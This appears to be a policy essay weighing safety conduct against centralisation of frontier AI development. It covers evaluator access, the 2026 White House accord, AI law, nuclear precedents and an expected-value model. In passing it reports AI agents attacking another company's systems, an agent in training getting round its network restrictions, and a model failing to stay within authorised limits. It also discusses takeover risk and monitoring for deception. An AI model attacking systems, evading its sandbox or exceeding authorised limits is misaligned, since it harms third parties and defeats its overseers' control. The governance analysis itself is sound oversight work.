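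*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. This is encouraging for advocates of better conduct, because a typical company could triple its score using practices that already exist. But the scores assess written frameworks, so a higher score would not show that the company's conduct had improved.

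*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The highest score was 83.3 per cent and the lowest was 13.3 per cent. Fifteen companies had built tools to identify content from their own systems, but only nine received credit for sharing information with other companies. Early signatories tended to score higher, though they may have signed early because they already intended to do most of what they promised.

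Internal rules also need somebody with the power to enforce them. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. It found that Meta had a reasonable written policy on whistleblowing but undermined that policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

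AI companies have sometimes paused training or shelved a release. After its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training had got round its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

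Giving up weeks of training during a race is better evidence of a company's concern than publishing a policy. But incidents prompted most of these pauses, so it is hard to credit them to years of work on safety frameworks. The shelved release is better evidence for the value of that work, because the company's own tests caught the problem before customers had the model. Outsiders know how complete the pauses were only from the companies and the press.

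A merger would end these policies along with the companies that wrote them. Staff might bring their habits to the new project, but secrecy laws would make it much riskier for them to speak out if managers ignored a danger.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like those behind the July attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model.

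Anthropic acted on its September promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

The Accenture arrangement is a weak spot. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, but it pays Accenture directly and the two firms run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. METR is more independent, but its team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob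 Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

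This is less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

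The restriction on conversations matters more because OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, that fear would deprive evaluators of much of the advantage of working on site.

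Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. This may be the most valuable term in the agreements, because a company gains less by hiding something if the evaluator can say that it was hidden. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

In a state-run project, evaluators would need security clearances and might not be able to publish at all. The US government's existing checks on private models give some idea of what to expect. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to review frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The administration then kept the framework private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*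 (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its publication, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing a law and that the public should be able to oversee how the government reviews models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. An independent board committee is to receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults. The accord also provides for meetings to set common standards and suggests that lawmakers may later make the steps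 compulsory (quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The accord covers most of the right functions but leaves each company in charge of them. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai calls this arrangement a giant loophole, though her firm sells this kind of assessment and so stands to gain from stricter rules. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'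 accord*.

The December meeting gave the accord deadlines, so journalists and members of Congress can now see whether a company has missed one. Besides hiring outside auditors, the companies agreed to form an internal team by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by that date.

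| Measure | What companies promised | What they had done by early December 2026 | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | To pause if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic dropped it in February | The published policy shows the change |
| Pauses in training | OpenAI would resume once it had more safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work | Company statements and press reports |
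| Anthropic's evaluators | Employee-like access | METR's team began work | METR is to publish its assessments |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Employee-like access | Four organisations agreed to narrower pilots | Apollo and Transluce have described their own terms |
| White House Accord | Four layers of control and audit | Companies agreed on dates | None until the auditors report |

The last column has the least evidence. Outsiders can confirm that companies changed a document or gave an outsider access, but they can't yet confirm that any of this made a model safer.

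### What law adds

A law can make a company keep a rule it would prefer to rewrite. For this to work, the law has to cover the dangerous activity, officials have to find out about violations, and the penalty has to be severe enough to deter them.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there must assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

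New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $1 million every eight minutes, and a company with that revenue could be fined up to about $2 billion under European law. The New York law is therefore more likely to work by exposing incidents than by deterring developers with fines.

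California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at frontier companies and requires incident reports. Two other Californian bills address the quality of outside checks. SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. This would reward companies for accepting inspection, but it could also encourage the private bodies to compete for business by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them, which would help with overseeing the auditors.

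Officials also use older laws. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety, ITPro reports. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Laws against deceptive practices make voluntary safety promises slightly more binding, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. Unfortunately, they also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

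Law and outside checks strengthen each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four steps in the evaluators' theory of change (access, discovery, report and response) succeeds 70 per cent of the time. All four then succeed 24 per cent of the time. If a law raised the chances of access and of a response to 95 per cent, that figure would rise to 44 per cent. This example illustrates why better tests alone can achieve so little.

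Most of this legal protection would not apply to a state-run project. The European rules exempt national security and do not cover a model that a government develops in secret and never puts on the European market. American states generally can't regulate a federal agency without the consent of Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission investigates businesses, not government agencies. Congress would have to write new rules for the project, ideally in the law that created it.

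### How American nuclear operators improved together

The best evidence that conduct can improve across a whole industry comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every American company that ran a reactor joined.

About every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The public does not see the grades, but at an annual meeting with their peers, chief executives learn how their plants compare. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Under US law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, so each company has a financial reason to care how the others behave.

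Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over the same two decades, reactors went from producing 56 per cent of their maximum possible output to 88 per cent. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after the accident and some utilities later came under market pressure to run their plants better. Reliable operation is also only an indirect measure of the chance of a meltdown.

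Peer pressure had limits too, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it needed a regulator's help. The institute criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the top executives soon left.

AI has some of these conditions. There are few frontier companies, they have agreed to meet and write common standards, and an accident at one quickly brings investigators to others. But AI companies compete for the same buyers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could teach each other without losing customers. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, and anyone can count their emergency shutdowns. AI models change every few months, and there is no agreed equivalent to that count. AI companies do not share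 the cost of each other's accidents, and no American regulator licenses them. The lack of a licensing regulator seems the most serious difference, because Peach Bottom's managers had ignored every milder form of pressure.

A similar institute would lose much of its force after a merger, because inspectors from rival companies and comparisons between them would disappear.

### Safety features for a single state-run project

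Hastings-Woodhouse asked what could replace these checks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and took no position on whether centralisation would be wise. She announced four priorities but described only three: finding out how hard alignment is, keeping open the option of abandoning a fast race to AGI, and planning from the start for the world after AGI. She also proposed seven features to support these priorities.

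| Feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous abilities, an emergency channel to leaders and protection for dissenters |
| Pause protocols | Clear danger thresholds, and authority for technical staff to halt a training run |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to approve or block training and internal use of models |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialist auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe |
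| Geopolitics division | Tracking rivals and planning for crises, including theft of weights and internal power grabs |
| Verification project | Research on ways to check that countries obey limits on AI |
| Automated research plan | Board-approved limits on what AI systems may do in the project's own research |

The pause protocol is the most concrete proposal. Any technical employee who suspected an imminent danger could stop a training run through one designated colleague, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the protocol, but thinks the need for senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

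At several points, including the start of pre-training and the first use of a model inside the project, the technical team would also have to give the board a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Moving on would take a supermajority of the board, so the burden of proof would fall on those who want to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone could make a watertight case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

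She wants reports every quarter, whenever effective computing power grows by a set multiple, and when a model shows a listed ability. Including the multiple is a sensible precaution in case progress speeds up. In 2025, OpenAI's threshold for new tests was a twofold increase in effective computing power, Anthropic's was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. With growth of about 7.5-fold a year, companies would reach those thresholds about every four, eight and eleven months, respectively. If automated research made progress nine times as fast, they would reach the fourfold threshold about every four weeks, and more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen between quarterly reports.

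Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project would have one advantage over separate companies, because its leaders could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore it. She recognises that fear of China could still tempt them to accept more risk. Her proposal largely leaves out the concentration of power, although the people who could seize the project might be the ones who appoint its board.

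The proposal needs Congress to give the board more authority than its closest precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the plants that make American nuclear weapons. That board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy has to answer its recommendations but can reject them.

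The US government's own nuclear record suggests how much such details matter. The Navy has run reactors since the 1950s and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. The first head of the utilities' institute was a retired admiral from that programme. The weapons plants belonged to the same government and had no domestic competitors either, but some of them, operating in secrecy, contaminated their surroundings for decades. Congress did not create a safety board for the plants until 1988, and the following year the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over environmental crimes.

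## Comparing the two by expected value

The US government ran both the Navy's reactors and the country's nuclear weapons plants, with very different results. A single AI project could turn out like either of them, and competing companies can also behave well or badly. Choosing between changing the number of projects and changing how they are run therefore requires estimating how likely each of these outcomes is, how good it would be, and how much an intervention could change the odds.

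*Expected value* combines these estimates. It is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability.

### A simple model

Let p be the chance that the West ends up with one project, and 1 − p the chance that it has several. A single project has a probability g₁ of being a good version, with value G₁, and otherwise is a bad version, with value B₁. The same quantities for several projects are gₙ, Gₙ and Bₙ. Values run from 0, for a permanent catastrophe such as extinction, to 1, for about the best future people could hope for.

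The expected value of each structure, and of the future as a whole, is then:

- One project: E₁ = g₁G₁ + (1 − g₁)B₁
- Several projects: Eₙ = gₙGₙ + (1 − gₙ)Bₙ
- Overall: V = pE₁ + (1 − p)Eₙ

A structure intervention that changes p by Δp is worth Δp × (E₁ − Eₙ). If Eₙ is larger than E₁, the valuable interventions make a merger less likely.

A conduct intervention that changes g₁ by Δg₁ and gₙ by Δgₙ is worth p × Δg₁ × (G₁ − B₁) + (1 − p) × Δgₙ × (Gₙ − Bₙ). The terms are weighted by p and 1 − p because improving a structure only helps if that structure comes about. For example, a design for an accountable national project has no effect unless a government founds one.

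The values should describe the two structures at the same level of AI capability, not on the same date. A commenter on Forethought's forum post recommended this because nearly all the dangers depend on what the AI can do, and suggested counting any change in the pace of development separately. A co-author replied that centralising would itself alarm China, whatever the AI could do at the time. That effect belongs in G₁ and B₁.

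### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose p is 0.2 and both g₁ and gₙ are 0.4. Suppose also that a single project is worth 0.9 if good and 0.4 if bad, while several projects are worth 0.85 if good and 0.5 if bad. The single project has both the best and the worst outcome because it could coordinate safety well but would leave fewer checks on its leaders.

The expected value of one project is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, and that of several is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64. Preventing a merger is therefore slightly better than causing one, but changing p by one percentage point changes the expected value by only 0.0004. Raising g by one percentage point in both structures adds 0.01 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.0038. For the two kinds of intervention to tie, p would have to be 9.5 times as easy to change as g.

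Most of the conduct intervention's value, 0.0028 of the 0.0038, comes from the case where there are several projects, because that case is more likely. An intervention that works only on separate companies, such as comparing their safety records, is still worth seven times as much per point as a structure intervention, and one that works only on a single project is worth two and a half times as much as a structure intervention.

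Someone who thinks competition nearly always goes badly might lower gₙ to 0.1 and Bₙ to 0.2, and someone who thinks the same of a single project might lower g₁ and B₁ to those values. The table shows the result of each change if everything else stays the same.

| | First example | Pessimist about competition | Pessimist about a single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of one project | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
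| Expected value of several | 0.64 | 0.265 | 0.64 |
| Better direction for p | Down | Up | Down |
| Value of one point of p | 0.0004 | 0.0034 | 0.0037 |
| Value of one point of g in both structures | 0.0038 | 0.0062 | 0.0042 |
| How many times as movable p must be to tie | 9.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The two pessimists would campaign for opposite structures, but both have good reason to take structure seriously. Working on conduct has a large advantage over working on structure only for someone who thinks the two structures are about equally good on average.

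The pessimist about competition also holds a rather extreme view. On those numbers, even a bad single project, worth 0.4, is better than the average outcome with several projects, so a merger would be worthwhile even if it were certain to create an unaccountable monopoly. Many people who worry about racing would not accept that conclusion.

### Variation within structures and between them

In the first example, Hadshar and Davidson's claim is clearly true. The gap between good and bad versions is 0.5 for one project and 0.35 for several, while the two structures differ by only 0.04 on average.

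A more exact test splits the variance, the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean, into a part within structures and a part between them. The part within structures is p × g₁(1 − g₁)(G₁ − B₁)² + (1 − p) × gₙ(1 − gₙ)(Gₙ − Bₙ)², and the part between them is p(1 − p)(E₁ − Eₙ)². The part within structures makes up 99 per cent of the variance in the first example, 70 per cent for the pessimist about competition and 60 per cent for the pessimist about a single project.

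The claim therefore holds even for people who strongly prefer one structure. But they can't use it to decide where to work, because the share of variation measures how uncertain the future is, while the value of an intervention depends on which part of that uncertainty someone can change. For example, someone pessimistic about a single project should switch to working on structure as soon as p is slightly easier to change than g.

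Suppose a campaign with a fixed budget could work either on structure, lowering p by 2 percentage points, or on conduct, raising g by 0.1 points. In the first example, the work on structure is worth 0.0008 and the work on conduct 0.00038, even though conduct has by far the larger gap. Influence over p and g varies greatly from person to person. A president could raise p from 0.2 to 1 with one decision, if Congress agreed, while most researchers could hardly change it (see "What can change the structure, and how easily").

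A commenter on Forethought's forum post gave a good reason to expect that outsiders can influence conduct more easily than the number of projects. The president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralise, but they would delegate the details to people lower down, who are easier to reach and have more time to consider arguments. The commenter therefore suggested preparing advice for a president who has decided on a national project and asks how to make it go well. This argument applies to g₁ and is weaker for gₙ, because chief executives and legislators decide much of how companies behave.

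The case for conduct can fail completely if the good version can't be achieved. Suppose nothing can lift gₙ above zero, perhaps because companies always evade regulation. The gap between Gₙ and Bₙ then doesn't matter in practice, however wide it is. With the first example's other values, one point of p is worth 0.0010, the same as one point of g₁, the only part of conduct that anyone can still improve. If Bₙ is also 0.2, one point of p is worth four times as much as one point of g₁, and pushing for a merger is probably the best use of effort.

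The evidence in "What can improve the conduct of projects, and what it has achieved" suggests that gₙ is low but above zero. Companies with the same rivals differ widely in their safety practices, and nuclear operators improved together after Three Mile Island. But nobody has yet shown that an AI company can be made safe enough for the most dangerous systems.

It is also unclear which project should count when several exist. In a comment on Forethought's post, Xavier O'Rourke argued that a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, code and research priorities. He was talking about speed, but the same reasoning applies to safety. If the quality of each project is a random number between 0 and 1, a single project averages 0.5, while the best of five averages 0.83 and the worst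 0.17. Whether competition looks better than a single project therefore depends on whether the best project can protect everyone or the worst can cause a catastrophe.

### When nobody knows which structure is better

A small average difference between the structures can mean that structure matters little, or that it matters a lot but nobody knows which structure is better. If the two pessimists are equally likely to be right, one project is worse by only 0.0175 on average. But whichever of them is right, the true difference is more than a third of the scale. Hadshar and Davidson accept that centralisation could have large strategic effects, so their uncertainty about whether it is good or bad overall doesn't show that the difference between structures is small.

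Published views differ on whether AI development should be centralised. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that could eventually absorb the remaining projects. It predicts that this would give the partnership a clear lead and weaken the incentive to cut corners, and accepts that the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one. *All Watched Over* (2026), written after a discussion with Sam Altman, argues that AI must be built to distribute power from the start. It compares centralising now and sharing power later to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule. *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, but acknowledges that one might still be the best available option because separate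 developers may struggle to maintain high safety standards together.

Forethought's publications also do not all favor the same answer. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively judges an international project to be the most desirable feasible option, although it lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among the drawbacks compared with regulated companies. *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. In that case, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project than a company or a single government.

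These views don't flatly contradict the 2024 note. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* explains that Forethought explored a multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone. One of the note's co-authors wrote in the forum discussion that the case for combining American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, because the US government can regulate a race between its own companies but not a race with China. The co-author thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to this. Whether a merger has positive or negative expected value therefore depends on which projects merge, and a campaigner for "centralisation" in general might bring about the wrong merger.

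In some circumstances, a merged project could even spread power more widely than separate projects would. The forum version of Forethought's note points out that if several companies would put America far enough ahead to dominate the world, a slow merged project might let China keep up. The note gives this possibility little weight because it requires several unlikely conditions.

Research could reduce this uncertainty, but it is valuable only if someone can act on the answer. Suppose a funder thinks the two pessimists are equally likely to be right and can move p by 5 percentage points in either direction. Without research, the funder should oppose a merger, for an expected gain of about 0.0009. Knowing which pessimist was right would raise the expected gain to about 0.0176, so the research would be worth up to 0.0168, as much as raising g by 3.2 points.

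Real research would be much less reliable. If it identified the better structure 60 per cent of the time, it would be worth only about 0.0026, or half a point of g. If the funder could move p by only 0.1 points, even perfect research would be worth about 0.0003. Research into which structure is better is therefore most useful to people who can influence the decision, or who can expect the decision-makers to listen to them.

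Opposed campaigns can also cancel each other out. Suppose each pessimist has a budget that could move p by 3 points or g by 1 point. If the other does nothing, each gains more from working on structure than on conduct, about 0.010 for the pessimist about competition and 0.011 for the pessimist about a single project. If both work on structure, p doesn't change and neither gains anything. If both work on conduct, g rises by 2 points, which by their own estimates is worth 0.0124 to one and 0.0084 to the other.

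Both would benefit from agreeing to work on conduct, but either could do better still by campaigning on structure while the other works on conduct, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Work on conduct also has opponents, because companies lobby against costly rules, but hardly anyone campaigns for less safe AI as a goal in itself.

### How the risk of losing control changes the comparison

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is a bad idea, but this depends on their fairly low estimate of the probability of AI takeover. A critic in Forethought's forum discussion argued that the whole conclusion depends on that estimate. Concentrated power is a danger only if people remain in charge of AI. If a takeover is likely, the quality of the leading project matters much more than the number of projects close behind it.

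A small calculation shows how much the estimate matters. Suppose that, if people stay in control, merging the projects into one raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5 to 15 per cent, and that such a dictatorship is as bad as an AI takeover. If the chance of takeover is t with several projects and u with one, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.95 × (1 − t) with several projects and 0.85 × (1 − u) with one.

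| Chance of takeover with several projects | Chance at which a merger breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | None, even if the merger removes the risk |
| 20% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 44.1% |

At 50 per cent, a merger needs to reduce the risk of takeover by only about an eighth, which supports the critic's main point.

Hadshar replied that even a much higher estimate of takeover risk leaves it unclear whether centralisation is good, since a merger might intensify the race with China and so make a takeover more likely. She added that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, in which case a merger would need larger benefits to be justified. Her first point is stronger. A high risk makes any reduction more valuable, but advocates of a merger still have to show that it would reduce the risk.

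Researcher John Wentworth thought that centralisation would probably slow AI progress a great deal, and that the note had missed this effect, which he considered the most important. The note mentions bureaucracy only as a reason the lead over China might not grow. A co-author conceded that Wentworth could reasonably count delay as a benefit, because it gives people more time to solve alignment, but did not favour slowing projects through general incompetence, since a badly run project may also be bad at safety.

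### Four scenarios from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks that superhuman AI built in the near future would probably lead to human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond. Scher also made the urn argument for having fewer projects.

In *Light-Touch*, companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries keep AI weak by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them to impose a global moratorium, which might last decades. Barnett and Scher graded the danger in each scenario by their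 own judgement.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project does much better than Light-Touch on misuse, because fewer people could get hold of powerful AI. It does somewhat worse on war and on lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The two get the same grade on loss of control, the danger that worries MIRI most. If Low, Mid and High risk count as 1, 2 and 3, both plans score 10 in total, compared with 8 for sabotage and 5 for a halt. Giving loss of control more weight leaves the national project and Light-Touch tied.

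Barnett and Scher reject both. They consider a national project extremely dangerous because, among other things, it would have to keep its lead, avoid war and control AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves. People with very different estimates of the probability of doom therefore agree with Forethought that merging American companies would not clearly help.

However, the grades can't show whether variation within structures is larger than variation between them. The national project in the table is by definition racing for global dominance, and the companies in Light-Touch face few rules. Both are close to what Hadshar and Davidson would call bad versions. Barnett and Scher did not grade a cautious national project or a set of well-regulated companies, although they do list ways to make a national project somewhat safer.

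Their preferred option, a halt, targets the pace of AI development. They accept that governments lack the political will for one today, so for now they ask for an *Off Switch*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development worldwide if governments later decide to. For example, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and be able to check what companies use them for.

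The model can include this option. Let H be the value of a successful halt, m the chance that governments come to want a halt, and d the amount by which an Off Switch raises the chance that a halt succeeds. Building the switch is worth m × d × (H − V). Suppose m is 0.2, d is 0.3 and H is 0.85. In the first example V is 0.632, so the switch is worth about 0.013, the same as 3.4 points of g.

The switch looks far better on a view closer to MIRI's. If good versions of either structure are worth only 0.25 and bad ones 0.05, V is 0.13 and one point of g is worth 0.0020. With H at 0.7, the switch is worth 0.034, as much as 17 points of g. This is the best argument for looking beyond conduct, and it applies whether there is one project or several. The argument depends heavily on m and d, which nobody knows how to estimate well, and on whether governments could avoid abusing the powers a halt requires.

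Other people who think loss of control is likely favour different approaches. In Rodriguez's interview, Kokotajlo says he expects AI takeover by default. He gives a roughly 25 to 30 per cent chance to a better future, in which countries agree limits on AI, verify them through hardware and decide democratically what values the most powerful systems should have. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under the plan with the most support and 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He recommends working mainly on the less ambitious plans, including one in which a small team inside a company works to reduce the risk with limited computing power.

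The range from 7 to 75 per cent suggests that the gap between good and bad versions may be very wide, even for someone who fears takeover. Conduct does not explain the whole range, because the plans also differ in how much institutional support they need. But Greenblatt's recommendation shows that someone can estimate a high risk of takeover and still put conduct first, especially if they have access to the companies.

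### How Forethought's best guess could be wrong

Hadshar and Davidson list seven main ways in which they might be mistaken. Each corresponds to a change in the model's inputs.

| What might be true | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| A single project can be secure enough, but several can't | Gₙ and Bₙ fall |
| Regulation is very unlikely to restrain racing among western companies | gₙ falls |
| China speeds up less than the United States after a merger | G₁ and B₁ rise |
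| A single project can reliably share access and resist coups | g₁ rises |
| Takeover or world-ending weapons outweigh concentrated power | Outcomes that reduce those dangers gain value |
| A very good single project becomes achievable, or the achievable versions of several are poor | g₁ rises or gₙ falls |
| Centralisation is close to inevitable | p approaches 1 |

The first four and the sixth would strengthen the case for a merger. The fifth would do so only if a merger reduces those dangers. If centralisation is inevitable, each point of improvement in g₁ is worth 0.0050 in the first example, five times as much as when p is 0.2.

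Forethought also warns that good versions of the two structures are probably correlated, because both need the US government to do a good job of either running one project or regulating several. A more competent government would therefore raise both g₁ and gₙ.

In the first example, if g₁ and gₙ are equal, one project is better than several only when both values exceed two-thirds. At 0.7, the expected values are almost the same, 0.750 for one project and 0.745 for several. At 0.1, they are 0.450 and 0.535. A merger therefore helps little if the government could also regulate companies well, and does real harm if it couldn't. On national security, Hastings-Woodhouse similarly warns that a careless and insecure central project could do more damage than the present arrangement.

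One person in the forum discussion had started to draft a similar analysis, but stopped weighing the benefits of a US-led project because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who would neither understand nor care about the dangers. Other readers disagreed with this prediction. Even so, an advocate of centralisation should use the g₁ of the project that the present government would probably create, which may be much lower than the g₁ of the best design on paper.

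### Neglected work and backfire

*Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem already receives. The first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities, so later people tend to achieve less. Suppose doubling the number of people working on structure always moves p by the same number of points as doubling the number working on conduct moves g. If 9.5 times as many people work on conduct as on structure, one more person working on structure would move p 9.5 times as much as they would move g by working on conduct. This would cancel the advantage of conduct in the first example.

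Research on structure looks neglected, though nobody appears to have a reliable count of people in either field. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that most of its papers come from a line of research the organisation does not currently plan to continue. This could mean that useful questions remain open, or that researchers who know the subject well expect little from more work on it. Neglect is a reason to do more of this research only if the few people already doing it have been making progress.

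Neglectedness also matters less for work on the number of projects when campaigns oppose each other. Few people may be campaigning for a merger, but if the campaign suddenly had a chance of succeeding, companies, investors and civil liberties groups could join in to oppose it.

Interventions can also backfire. A 25 per cent chance of doing as much harm as the intended good halves an intervention's expected value, and a 50 per cent chance reduces it to zero. A conduct intervention might backfire because a weak audit reassures lawmakers who would otherwise have passed a law, or because a company trains its models to pass a published test.

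Structure interventions are more exposed to this danger. A campaign for a cautious national project may help politicians who want a reckless one, and a campaign that changes p as planned still does harm if its supporters are wrong about which direction is better. Mistakes about structure are also harder to correct. Lawmakers can replace a bad audit rule while the companies continue to exist, but a merged project may soon have more influence over the government than the people who want to break it up.

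## Designs that combine the two, and the question of timing

Some proposals would put one authority in charge of the most dangerous steps in AI development and leave the rest to competing companies. These proposals blur the division between structure and conduct, because the number of projects may stay the same while the authority gains power over all of them.

### Is a strict regulator a form of centralisation?

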